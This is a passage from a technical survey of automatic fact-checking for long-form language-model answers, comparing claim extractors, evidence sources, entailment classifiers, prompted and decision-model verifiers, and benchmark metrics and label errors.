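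Human checks of claim extraction have found different rates of faults. Four annotators in the VeriFact study read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to real users' prompts, and found 12.7% incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition and 38% had an ambiguous subject. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that 409 of 410 claims were faithful to the answer and 397 could be understood without context. The gold claim would pass the second test. The answers in that study were also biographies and descriptions of scientific and geographical subjects, which contain fewer conditions and causal links than answers to everyday questions.

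Model-based checks vary even more. GPT-4o judged 56.7% of SAFE's claims incomplete on a later VeriFact sample. The researchers deliberately picked answers with many faults, and the models' judgements of incompleteness agreed poorly with people's (an average kappa of 0.33). On peer reviews, *Peerify* (2026) used o4-mini to judge whether claims from three extractors made sense on their own, and the extractors scored only 0.33 to 0.52. The extractor that best matched the reference claims scored lowest.

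Incomplete claims mostly make a model look better than it is. When people repaired the incomplete claims in VeriFact's data, 24.9% of them changed label, leaving far fewer supported claims and more contradicted ones. If an eighth of claims are incomplete and a quarter of those change label, extraction alone affects about 3% of all labels. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different samples, but it is higher than the total error rate OpenAI reports for some models.

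### One article, all of Wikipedia or the web

Amatya and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the evidence source. They took the claims from biographies written by an untrained model and by versions of it trained with five factuality methods, and checked them twice with the same verifier, first against web search results and then against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model, precision fell from 0.351 with web search to 0.140 with Wikipedia, and the drop was about twenty points for every method that writes long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

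The ranking also changed. Under web search, models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO ranked slightly below the untrained model, but the gaps were not statistically significant. Under Wikipedia, both ranked above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. The choice of source can therefore decide whether a training method appears to work.

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024), the paper behind another of the five methods, came to a different conclusion. It replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches and reported "very little impact" on the outcome. It based this on the correlations between the two versions' counts, which were 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

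A correlation can be high even when the scores are far apart. Suppose three answers have 10, 20 and 30 supported claims under web search, and 4, 8 and 12 under Wikipedia. The correlation is 1, even though precision is 60% lower under Wikipedia. Counts also rise with answer length under either source, which raises the correlation. Huang and Chen's figures suggest that the two sources rank answers similarly, but don't show that they give similar error rates.

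The two Wikipedia conditions also differed greatly. Huang and Chen searched 33 million passages from the whole encyclopedia, with model-written queries and up to two searches per claim. Amatya and colleagues searched a single article, matching words against 25-word windows, so some of their twenty points may come from weak retrieval. A single article can omit facts that other Wikipedia pages state, as Zamfir Arbore's did. Zhao and colleagues compared three pipelines with human labels on 786 biography claims. FActScore, which uses one Wikipedia page, agreed with the labels 70% of the time; SAFE, which uses Google, 84%; and Zhao and colleagues' own method, which tries Wikipedia first and then Google, 89%. The annotators could search the whole internet, which favours the broader sources, and the pipelines differ in other ways.

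Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of FactAlign helps reconcile the findings. The released model scored 2.68 points above its base model with web search and 3.13 points above it with a rebuilt index of all of Wikipedia. A comparison between two models can therefore hold when the evidence source changes from the web to a full encyclopedia. That doesn't make the error rates interchangeable, and it is little evidence that the comparison would hold with a single article.

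### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in view

Storing the evidence also lets an evaluator see whether a wrong label comes from the search or the judgement. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) does this for 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, 93 from its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. In the main experiment, the judge was a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and it read at most eight passages per claim.

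The first set of stores contained only evidence that the datasets' annotators had identified, so almost any search would find it. One search returned all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system was still wrong on 78 of the 293 claims. Accuracy was 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC, where always answering "refuted" would score 66%.

The most common mistake was to answer "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators had marked supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the judge had all the evidence. The judge itself abstained in 15 cases. For example, it did not conclude that a film described as science fiction wasn't a horror film, or that a story from a satirical website was false.

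In the other 18 cases the judge reached a decisive verdict, but a validation rule changed it to "not enough information". These rules are code that makes this change when the rest of the judge's reply doesn't support the verdict. In five cases the judge had correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted but had written "supported" in the verdict field. Eight replacements came from a rule about quotations, which requires an extra check when a claim contains a reporting word such as "declared". The rule matched "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states". Over all 293 claims, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and produced five. On AVeriTeC they lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%.

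At least 22 of the 34 claims were refuted, so the mistakes on them would not count as errors in an evaluation with two labels. Factual precision falls because the system failed to accept some supported claims.

### Ten judges on identical passages

To test whether other models behave the same way, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same stored passages for the 293 claims. A comparison of verifiers needs this design. The table shows accuracy after the validation rules, the number of decisive claims (out of 215) that ended as "not enough information", and the net number of correct verdicts that the rules added or removed.

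| Judge | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Ended as "not enough information" | Net effect of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% | 50 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 44 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 | 0 |
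| Phi-4 14B | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 60 | +3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 40 | −5 |

No judge is best on all three datasets, and the largest isn't best on any of them. The smallest had the fewest abstentions, but these claims and rules come from a project built around that model, which may have helped it. Of the 476 abstentions, 391 came from the judges' own answers and the rules caused the other 85.

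The rules also affect which judge looks better. Muse Glimmer and Mistral Small each have 202 correct verdicts in the table, but without the rules they would have 217 and 209, respectively. Muse Glimmer's output often rated the evidence as covering too little of a claim it had accepted, and one rule overturned 15 of its verdicts for that reason. An evaluator who saves only the final label would attribute these changes to the model instead of the rule.

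This part of the study used an earlier prompt without the quotation rule. Pavlíček and colleagues also didn't check whether these passages contained the complete evidence, so the finding about 33 of 34 claims applies only to the 9B judge in the main experiment. For 26 claims, at least seven judges ended with "not enough information". Those claims may be hard to judge, or the passages may have lacked some of the evidence.

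### The same claims with full evidence stores

Pavlíček and colleagues then replaced the small stores with the full collections, which hold 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER datasets and 55 million passages of archived web text for AVeriTeC. With the same judge and a single search, accuracy fell by 19.0 points on FEVER, 17.2 on FEVER 2.0 and 29.0 on AVeriTeC.

Missing evidence doesn't explain the Wikipedia results. With the full Wikipedia, the judge received the complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any, down from 127 with the small stores, but it still judged 101 of the 128 correctly. Accuracy fell on the claims that annotators had marked "not enough information", where correct verdicts dropped from 49 of 65 to 14. The small stores had held nothing about the subject of most of these claims, so abstaining was easy. The full Wikipedia held related pages, and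 the judge then usually answered "supported" or "refuted". The researchers didn't check whether those pages justified the new verdicts, so some of the verdicts may be right and the labels wrong. Where "supported" was wrong, it would count as a miss in a long-form evaluation.

Retrieval was poor on AVeriTeC. Only 39 of the 99 claims with cited web pages had every cited page in the store, and the judge received all the cited pages for just six claims. But the evidence had also changed from the annotators' short answers to raw web text, so retrieval may not account for the whole 29 points.

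Longer searches didn't recover the loss. A search agent that made eight to eleven model calls per claim scored higher than a single search, which made about one, on two datasets and lower on the third, but all three differences were within the margin of error. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, again without a clear difference.

These are short benchmark claims, and the researchers used all 293 while developing the system, so the exact percentages won't carry over to long AI-written answers. But the results show that a verifier tested only on hand-picked evidence may do much worse on real search results, so an evaluator should store passages from the same retriever the evaluation will use.

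### Telling a retrieval failure from a judgement failure

The test starts with a verdict that disagrees with a human label, and the evaluator first rules out other causes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also attributes errors to faulty claims and debatable human labels, and describes multi-part claims that passed because the evidence supported one part. The verdict may also be unstable. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same requests twice with randomness turned off, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. Rerunning the request shows whether the mistake persists.

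A person then reads the stored passages, without looking anything up, and decides whether they support the claim under the written definition:

| | Stored passages support the claim | Stored passages don't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier wrongly rejected it** | judgement failure | retrieval failure, if adding the missing passage corrects the verdict |
| **Verifier wrongly accepted it** | evidence failure, such as an unreliable page or a namesake | judgement failure |

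If the verifier still rejects the claim after the evaluator adds the missing passage, both stages failed. For any judgement failure, the model's saved reply shows whether the model made the mistake or a later rule changed its verdict.

In the Holloway example, rejecting the Ottawa claim was a retrieval failure if the verifier accepts the claim once it has the missing passage. Accepting the 1931 claim was a judgement failure, because a passage that mentioned only "the 1930s" wasn't enough to support it. The retriever should also have found the sentence giving 1934.

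The 1931 claim gets the same label whether it is checked against the stored passages or the whole article. The article supports the Ottawa claim but the stored passages don't, so a verifier given only those passages is correct to reject it. Comparing verdict models therefore requires human labels based on the stored passages, while estimating the whole pipeline's error rate requires labels based on the full source.

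## Verifiers that judge a claim against supplied text

Once the claims and passages are saved, the remaining choice is which model judges the claims. It can be a small classifier trained to decide whether a text supports a claim, or a general-purpose language model prompted to label the claim using the passages. Neither looks anything up, unlike the verifiers with web search that some evaluations use.

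### Classifiers trained on entailment

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim and returns a probability for each of three labels: the passage entails the claim (the claim follows from the passage), contradicts it, or does neither. If the passage is "Holloway joined the survey in 1934", a good classifier puts most of the probability on "contradicts" for the claim about 1931 and on "neither" for the claim about the organ.

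AI-written answers are harder to check than the examples that early classifiers learned from. A single sentence often states several facts, and the support for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the source. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) therefore made training data with both features in *MiniCheck*.

In the first method, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. If the fact is that Holloway studied at Dalhousie, the pair might be "Holloway attended the same university as her brother" and "Her brother was a Dalhousie graduate". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, which gives a supported example. Rewriting the document without one of the sentences usually gives an unsupported example, and GPT-4 checks for and discards cases where the remaining text still supports the fact.

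The second method starts from documents written by people. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document in one sentence, and the researchers delete the document's sentences one at a time, relabelling the summary's facts after each deletion. Both methods yield near-identical documents with opposite labels, so a model can't do well just by matching topics and words.

The final training set had 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an older entailment dataset, with its "contradicts" and "neither" labels merged into "unsupported". The table compares the resulting verifier with others on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark the researchers assembled from human-labelled claims. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

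| Verifier | Parameters | Training examples for this task | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 | $7.39 |
| FT5-ANLI-L | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | not public | none | 69.6 | $4.75 |
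| GPT-4, prompted | not public | none | 75.3 | $107 |

FT5-ANLI-L and MiniCheck-FT5 both start from the same version of Google's T5, so the 13-point gap between them comes from their training data. Bespoke Labs also used only 35,000 examples to train a later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*.

### From a score to a verdict

These models return a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a label. In Bespoke Labs' demonstration, the document describes students gathering in a library to study for final exams. The claim that they are preparing for an examination scores 0.984, and the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.011. With several passages, MiniCheck scores each one separately and keeps the best result. For a claim *c*, passages *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a score *z*, the verdict is

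$$V(c)=\text{supported}\quad\text{if}\quad \max_j z(D_j,c)>0.5$$

A claim that needs support from two passages together fails under this rule unless the evaluator joins the passages first. Each extra passage also increases the chance that the classifier will accept a false claim.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) also uses the contradiction score. It splits the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, giving up to 31 overlapping pieces in total, and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability. A claim scores near zero if the source never mentions it and below zero if the source contradicts it, so the score distinguishes "not enough evidence" from "contradicted". However, if the verifier wrongly finds a contradiction in a single piece, a well-supported claim can get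 a low score.

Raising the threshold for accepting a claim reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* tests every system without tuning, and its maintainers recommend trying other thresholds in practice. Changing the threshold may make little difference, because most of these classifiers give scores close to 0 or 1.

### Prompting a general model

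A prompted verifier receives the definition of "supported", the passages, the claim and a list of allowed answers. The prompt can also include solved examples (few-shot) or leave them out (zero-shot), and either kind can ask the model to reason before answering.

The main advantage of a prompted model over a trained classifier is that an evaluator can change the criterion by editing the prompt. A classifier learned its criterion from its training labels, so the written definition given earlier doesn't affect it. If the evaluation counts rounded figures as supported and the classifier tends to reject them, the evaluator has to retrain it or accept the errors.

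A general model also brings its own prior judgment of the claim. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested seven language models as verifiers and found that most already had a stable verdict on more than 80% of the claims before receiving any evidence. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that judges often fall back on their own answer when the reference contradicts it.

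Asking a verifier to reason doesn't always help. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model scored 55.7 on LLM-AggreFact when it answered directly and 51.4 when prompted to reason first. After training on worked reasoning, it scored 78.1, compared with 57.5 for a version trained without the reasoning. But an 8-billion-parameter model, described below, scored the same either way.

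In 2026, several companies released a third type, called decision models. Like prompted models, they take instructions, but they return only a probability for each allowed answer, which makes them cheap and fast. Examples are Perplexity's Decider, Cloudflare's Clef, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1.

### Cost, speed, repeatability and length

In 2024, GPT-4 cost over 400 times as much as MiniCheck-FT5, and the gap between cheap and expensive verifiers is still large. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), judging 2,675 answers against their sources cost $10.97 with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and $0.09 with Perplexity's model. At those rates, 100,000 judgements cost about $410 and $3. Either is affordable for a single evaluation, but using a verifier as a training reward may require many millions of judgements.

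Speed rarely determines which verifier to choose for an evaluation, because hosted models can handle many requests in parallel. Gpt-6-sol took 2 seconds per answer, and the decision models took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck processes more than 500 documents a minute on one graphics card.

Repeatability is a better reason to choose a classifier. Anyone who downloads one and keeps the threshold fixed can reproduce its labels years later, apart from tiny numerical differences. Pavlíček and colleagues found that prompted models can give different verdicts on identical requests. Providers can also update or withdraw hosted models. Liu and colleagues could not report a version for four of the six models they tested, including both from OpenAI.

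Oukelmoun and colleagues report that their classifier-based system gave much steadier results than prompted judges across three families of language model. Part of that steadiness comes from the design, in which the language model only extracts the claims and the same classifier always judges them.

Length limits matter less than they used to. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck reads up to 32,000 tokens at once, while the five passages that FActScore retrieves for a claim total about 1,300 tokens. Accuracy may still fall well before the input reaches the limit. In *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), one decision model scored 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on documents of 800 words or more. The long documents came from a different mix of datasets, so length may explain only part of the drop.

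### What balanced accuracy and macro F1 hide

LLM-AggreFact now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, including summaries of news and meetings, answers based on search results, and sentences from Wikipedia. It ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy, calculated for each dataset and then averaged. In terms of the miss rate *M* and the false-alarm rate *A*,

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{(1-A)+(1-M)}{2}=\frac{1+J}{2},\qquad J=1-M-A$$

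where *J* is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Balanced accuracy is more useful than plain accuracy here, because people labelled 78% of the benchmark's claims supported. A verifier that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 78% but a balanced accuracy of 50.

Balanced accuracy depends only on the sum of *M* and *A*. The verifier in the Holloway example had a false-alarm rate of 1/6 and a miss rate of 1/2, so its balanced accuracy is 0.67. A verifier with those two rates swapped would also score 0.67, although it would reject half of the true claims.

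Macro F1, the other common measure, is the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported labels. For the Holloway example it is also 0.67. Unlike balanced accuracy, it depends on how common unsupported claims are. If the same verifier judged 60 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones with the same error rates, it would wrongly flag 10 supported claims for every unsupported claim it caught. Its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.67, but its macro F1 would drop to 0.53. Macro F1 on a benchmark with equal numbers of both labels is therefore a poor predictor of macro F1 on claims from an accurate model, which are mostly supported.

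### Equal scores from opposite mistakes

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, two judges had the same score but made opposite errors. They were tested on finding what the paper calls context inconsistency in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and data descriptions that six language models wrote from source texts. Each judge read the source and a whole response, then decided whether anything in the response conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. Human annotators had found at least one such problem in 943 of the 2,675 responses, or 35%. The last column shows the share of responses that each judge would report as having a problem, calculated from its two error rates.

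| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7 | 84.6 | 26% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7 | 78.9 | 52% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5 | 82.1 | 37% |
| d1 | 41% | 7% | 75.8 | 77.3 | 25% |
| Clef | 60% | 3% | 68.2 | 69.4 | 16% |
| gpt-6-luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0 | 53.0 | 80% |

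Perplexity's model and gpt-6-sol have the same balanced accuracy, but one would label half as many responses faulty as the other, and neither count is close to the true one. Perplexity's model has a clearly higher macro F1. Jev's errors are more evenly split between false positives and false negatives, so the share of responses it labels faulty is closest to 35%.

Gpt-6-sol's false alarms could be mistakes, or it could have applied the definition more literally than the annotators did, as GPT-5.4 may have done in Valjakka and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per task, so their results don't settle this. Gpt-6-sol's stated confidence wouldn't help much either, because it was at least 0.9 for 69% of the model's mistakes across all five types of error they tested.

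These rates apply to whole responses and shouldn't be used for single claims. A response with several errors gives a judge several chances to notice one. Perplexity's model caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors, but only 57% of those with one. A long response also contains more sentences that could trigger a false alarm.

The leaderboard shows that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it judges single claims or whole responses. LLM-AggreFact splits RAGTruth's responses into 16,371 claims. Clef's balanced accuracy is 87.3 on those claims but 68.2 on whole responses, while Jev's drops only from 87.0 to 82.5. The prompts may also have differed, but a judge's rank on claims clearly doesn't carry over to whole responses.

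The same judge can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. Jev missed 81% of the cases in which step-by-step reasoning contradicted itself, but it wrongly flagged 56% of the responses that had followed their instructions.

### When the benchmark's labels are wrong

Benchmark results also depend on the human labels being right. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) took examples from 14 datasets: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that need facts from several documents) and CoverBench (complex material such as financial tables). A language model first removed statements that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and a text-matching step removed statements copied almost word for word from the document. Balancing the two labels left 1,749 examples.

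Re-reading each example takes about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to choose which ones people should re-examine. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the human label in about 40% of cases. The researchers then used three more prompts to check whether the disagreeing model's explanation was complete, coherent and sound, and 344 examples passed all three checks.

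Two of the researchers then read each of the 344, and answered whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the original label was wrong. This was true of 117 examples, or 6.7% of the whole set. In 68 cases the model was wrong. The other 159, or 9.1% of the set, were ambiguous:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What causes it |
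|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or indirect, for example when it gives a surname and the claim gives a full name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading, or is vague |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The claim follows only with outside knowledge, such as that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on rounding, as with 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim |
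| Other | 2.5% | |

Many of these cases need a rule rather than a better verifier. An evaluator can decide in advance whether to accept rounded numbers and common knowledge, and write that decision into the definition.

A benchmark with two labels also has to classify partial support as either supported or unsupported. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), the source of one of the 11 datasets, let annotators mark evidence as partial support. Its example is a claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, with evidence that confirms only that he is CEO.

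### How the corrections changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues called the corrected set ClearFacts and put the 159 ambiguous examples in a separate set, GrayFacts. The table gives macro F1 for the six highest-ranked verifiers, with ranks in brackets. All the language models used a zero-shot prompt. "R1" marks versions trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1.

| Verifier | Before correction | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
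|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth. With about 1,590 examples, each score has a margin of error of roughly two points, so the order from third to sixth isn't reliable. MiniCheck's drop relative to o1, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 behind, is much clearer.

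Some of this could have come from using language models to pick which examples to re-examine. Every correction moved a label towards a language model's verdict, and nobody re-examined labels that all four models agreed with. Seo and colleagues limited the bias by leaving those four models out of this ranking and having people make the final decision on each label.

Some bias may remain because the annotators read a model's reasoning before deciding, and because several ranked models come from the same companies as the four. MiniCheck has a connection too, since Llama 3.1 405B generated its synthetic training data.

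The selection probably also explains the odd results on GrayFacts, where o1 scored lower than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (13.5). An example could only enter GrayFacts if a language model had disagreed with its original label, so similar models were bound to score badly against those labels. MiniCheck, which was not used in the selection, scored highest. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that the source datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. They also warn that the combined 16% of faulty or ambiguous examples applies to their filtered sample, not the full datasets.

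### Few-shot prompts and multi-step claims

Adding nine solved examples to the prompt raised the scores of all but one of the 12 language models. GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3 on ClearFacts, and o1 scored highest of all, at 88.7. The choice of examples made little difference, since GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine.

The examples also made the models stricter. o1 accepted about 86% of the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts without examples and about 60% with them, close to MiniCheck's 56%. Adding examples can thus change a measured error rate even when the claims and the model stay the same.

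MiniCheck was weak at multi-step reasoning. It scored 76.8 on Hover, against 87.9 for o1 with examples, and 60.0 on CoverBench, against 78.5. On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, the gap was much smaller (86.7 against 90.9), and MiniCheck beat every zero-shot model in the ranking except Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its fall to fifth place therefore depends on including the harder datasets. This weakness matters less for an evaluation whose claims each state one event than for one that checks comparisons or calculations.

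Better training data can narrow the gap. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ANLI and 25,200 synthetic claims that require facts from several documents. It scored 83.8 on ClearFacts, compared with 81.1 when trained on ANLI alone, and most of the gain came from Hover and CoverBench. This model did equally well with and without written reasoning.

### The newest standings

When Hobbs and Hinson rechecked the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 15 November 2026, the top entries were all decision models. Their own product, GauntletScore, combines two decision models with a general model and scored slightly higher than those entries. The table shows three of the 11 datasets. It also includes two verifiers from 2024, but omits their averages because they cover only ten datasets.

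| Verifier | Average | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Claims from chatbot answers (FactCheck-GPT) | Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 81.9 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 87.1 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 83.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
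| GPT-4 (2024) | – | 66.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | – | 69.9 | 74.7 | 72.2 |

GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5 and includes the scores of all five decision models, so the order at the top means very little. Every dataset counts equally in the average, whether it has 358 claims or 16,371. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them would add 0.08 points to a verifier's average, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max.

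The labels on that dataset are also doubtful. Seo and colleagues' sample included 47 AggreFact-CNN examples labelled unsupported, but only 21 unsupported examples remained after correction.

FactCheck-GPT is the most relevant dataset for evaluating long answers, because its claims are single facts extracted from chatbot answers. GPT-4's 2024 score on it is still level with the current leaders. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averages 77.4, about two points behind the top. Anyone can download it, but its licence excludes commercial use.

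Balanced accuracy again doesn't show how strict each verifier is. Hobbs and Hinson ran GauntletScore's three component models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims. One of the decision models had a false-alarm rate of 10.5% and a miss rate of 32.2%. The general model's rates were 20.3% and 20.5%, but its balanced accuracy was only one point higher. These rates are for individual claims, unlike the earlier rates for whole responses.

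### From a leaderboard to a shortlist

The same verifier can also score very differently across studies. On SciFact, MiniCheck reached a macro F1 of about 90 in Seo and colleagues' test, while ThinknCheck's comparison implies a balanced accuracy of 50, the same as guessing. A gap that large probably comes from differences in set-up, such as the text each team supplied or how it merged the labels.

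*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-tested five automatic factuality measures on 11 datasets and found that they often disagreed with each other and gave inaccurate estimates of whole systems' performance. The measures were also biased against heavily paraphrased text and against claims whose support lay in distant parts of the source. A model that paraphrases more could therefore get a higher measured error rate without making more errors.

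An evaluator can use benchmark scores to make a shortlist, dropping verifiers that do badly on the datasets most like their own claims and treating those within about two points of each other as tied. Among the rest, candidates that err in different directions are worth keeping, for example a MiniCheck model, a decision model and a general model with a few-shot prompt. To choose between them, the evaluator needs their miss and false-alarm rates on their own claims, which no leaderboard can provide.

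## Larger models with web search used as oracles

The classifiers and prompted models described so far judge whatever text the evaluator supplies. Many evaluations instead give each claim to a larger model, let it search the web, and treat its labels as correct. Researchers often call a reference verifier used this way an oracle. The evaluator doesn't control the evidence an oracle uses, and a wrong label may come from a poor search, a mistaken judgement or false information on the web.

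### The search loop

Take the claim that Holloway joined the survey in 1931. A search-using verifier typically works like this:

1. It reads the claim, and in some systems the whole answer, to work out who and what the claim is about.
2. It writes a query, such as "Maren Holloway geological survey".
3. It reads the results, either as short snippets or as full pages.
4. It decides whether they settle the claim. If they mention only her maps, it writes another query, perhaps "When did Maren Holloway join the survey?"
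5. It returns a verdict, often with links and a short explanation.

Systems differ mainly in how they decide when to stop searching. The verifier in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, receives a list of questions about the claim and a history of its searches, and chooses "search" or "answer" at each turn. *OpenFC* (2026) instructs its agent to look for evidence on both sides, to stop once it can justify a decision, and to use no evidence from after a stated cut-off date. The agent in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each document, then asks follow-up questions to recover details the summary left out. It searches again until the evidence is sufficient or the budget runs out. SAFE, the best-known verifier of this type, runs a fixed number of searches for every claim, five by default.

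Extra searching helps less than one might expect. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared a single search that returned three passages with an agent that could request a second search returning eight. The agent requested the second search for 16 of 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 17 of 55 climate claims from ClimateCheck.

| Evidence the verifier read | Accuracy on AVeriTeC | Accuracy on ClimateCheck |
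|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search on request | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The benchmark's own evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With the second search, the model got six more verdicts right on one dataset and two fewer on the other, differences too small to be conclusive. On both datasets, it did far worse than when it was given the right evidence.

Zhao and colleagues found many duplicate results among SAFE's five searches, and suspected that the extra text sometimes distracted the verifier. Their own method agreed with people more often than SAFE did. It sends at most one Google query per claim and costs $0.07 per answer, compared with $0.49 for SAFE. More searching can even remove evidence in the system that Pavlíček and colleagues built, which keeps at most eight passages and reselects them after each search, so a new passage can replace one needed for the verdict.

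### Larger models that answer from memory

A larger model that labels claims using only what it learned in training is a cheaper oracle. This can work for facts that thousands of documents repeat. It works badly for little-known people, whom the training text barely mentions, and for events after the training data end. If a fact has changed since then, such as who runs a company, the model may confidently reject an up-to-date claim.

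OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) illustrates how unreliable recall can be. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 without web access answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly, so it almost never declined to answer. Gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly. Newer models probably know more, and recognizing a false claim may be easier than producing a true answer. But if a model rarely declines to answer, the evaluator has little indication of which labels may be wrong.

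Long answers are even harder for models to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sentence with a hallucination is scored as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen sentence without, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.81–0.89 on trivia answers but only 0.58–0.68 on long-form answers.

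A stronger outside model should do better than these models did on their own text. But ChatGPT had a similar weakness as a FActScore estimator. It found other models' unsupported claims far less reliably from memory than with retrieved passages.

The larger model can still use its memory to filter claims before searching, as in Wan and colleagues' pipeline. This saves money, but the model never searches for a false claim that it confidently labels as true from memory, and the tested model may make the same mistake.

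### SAFE and its 100 disagreements

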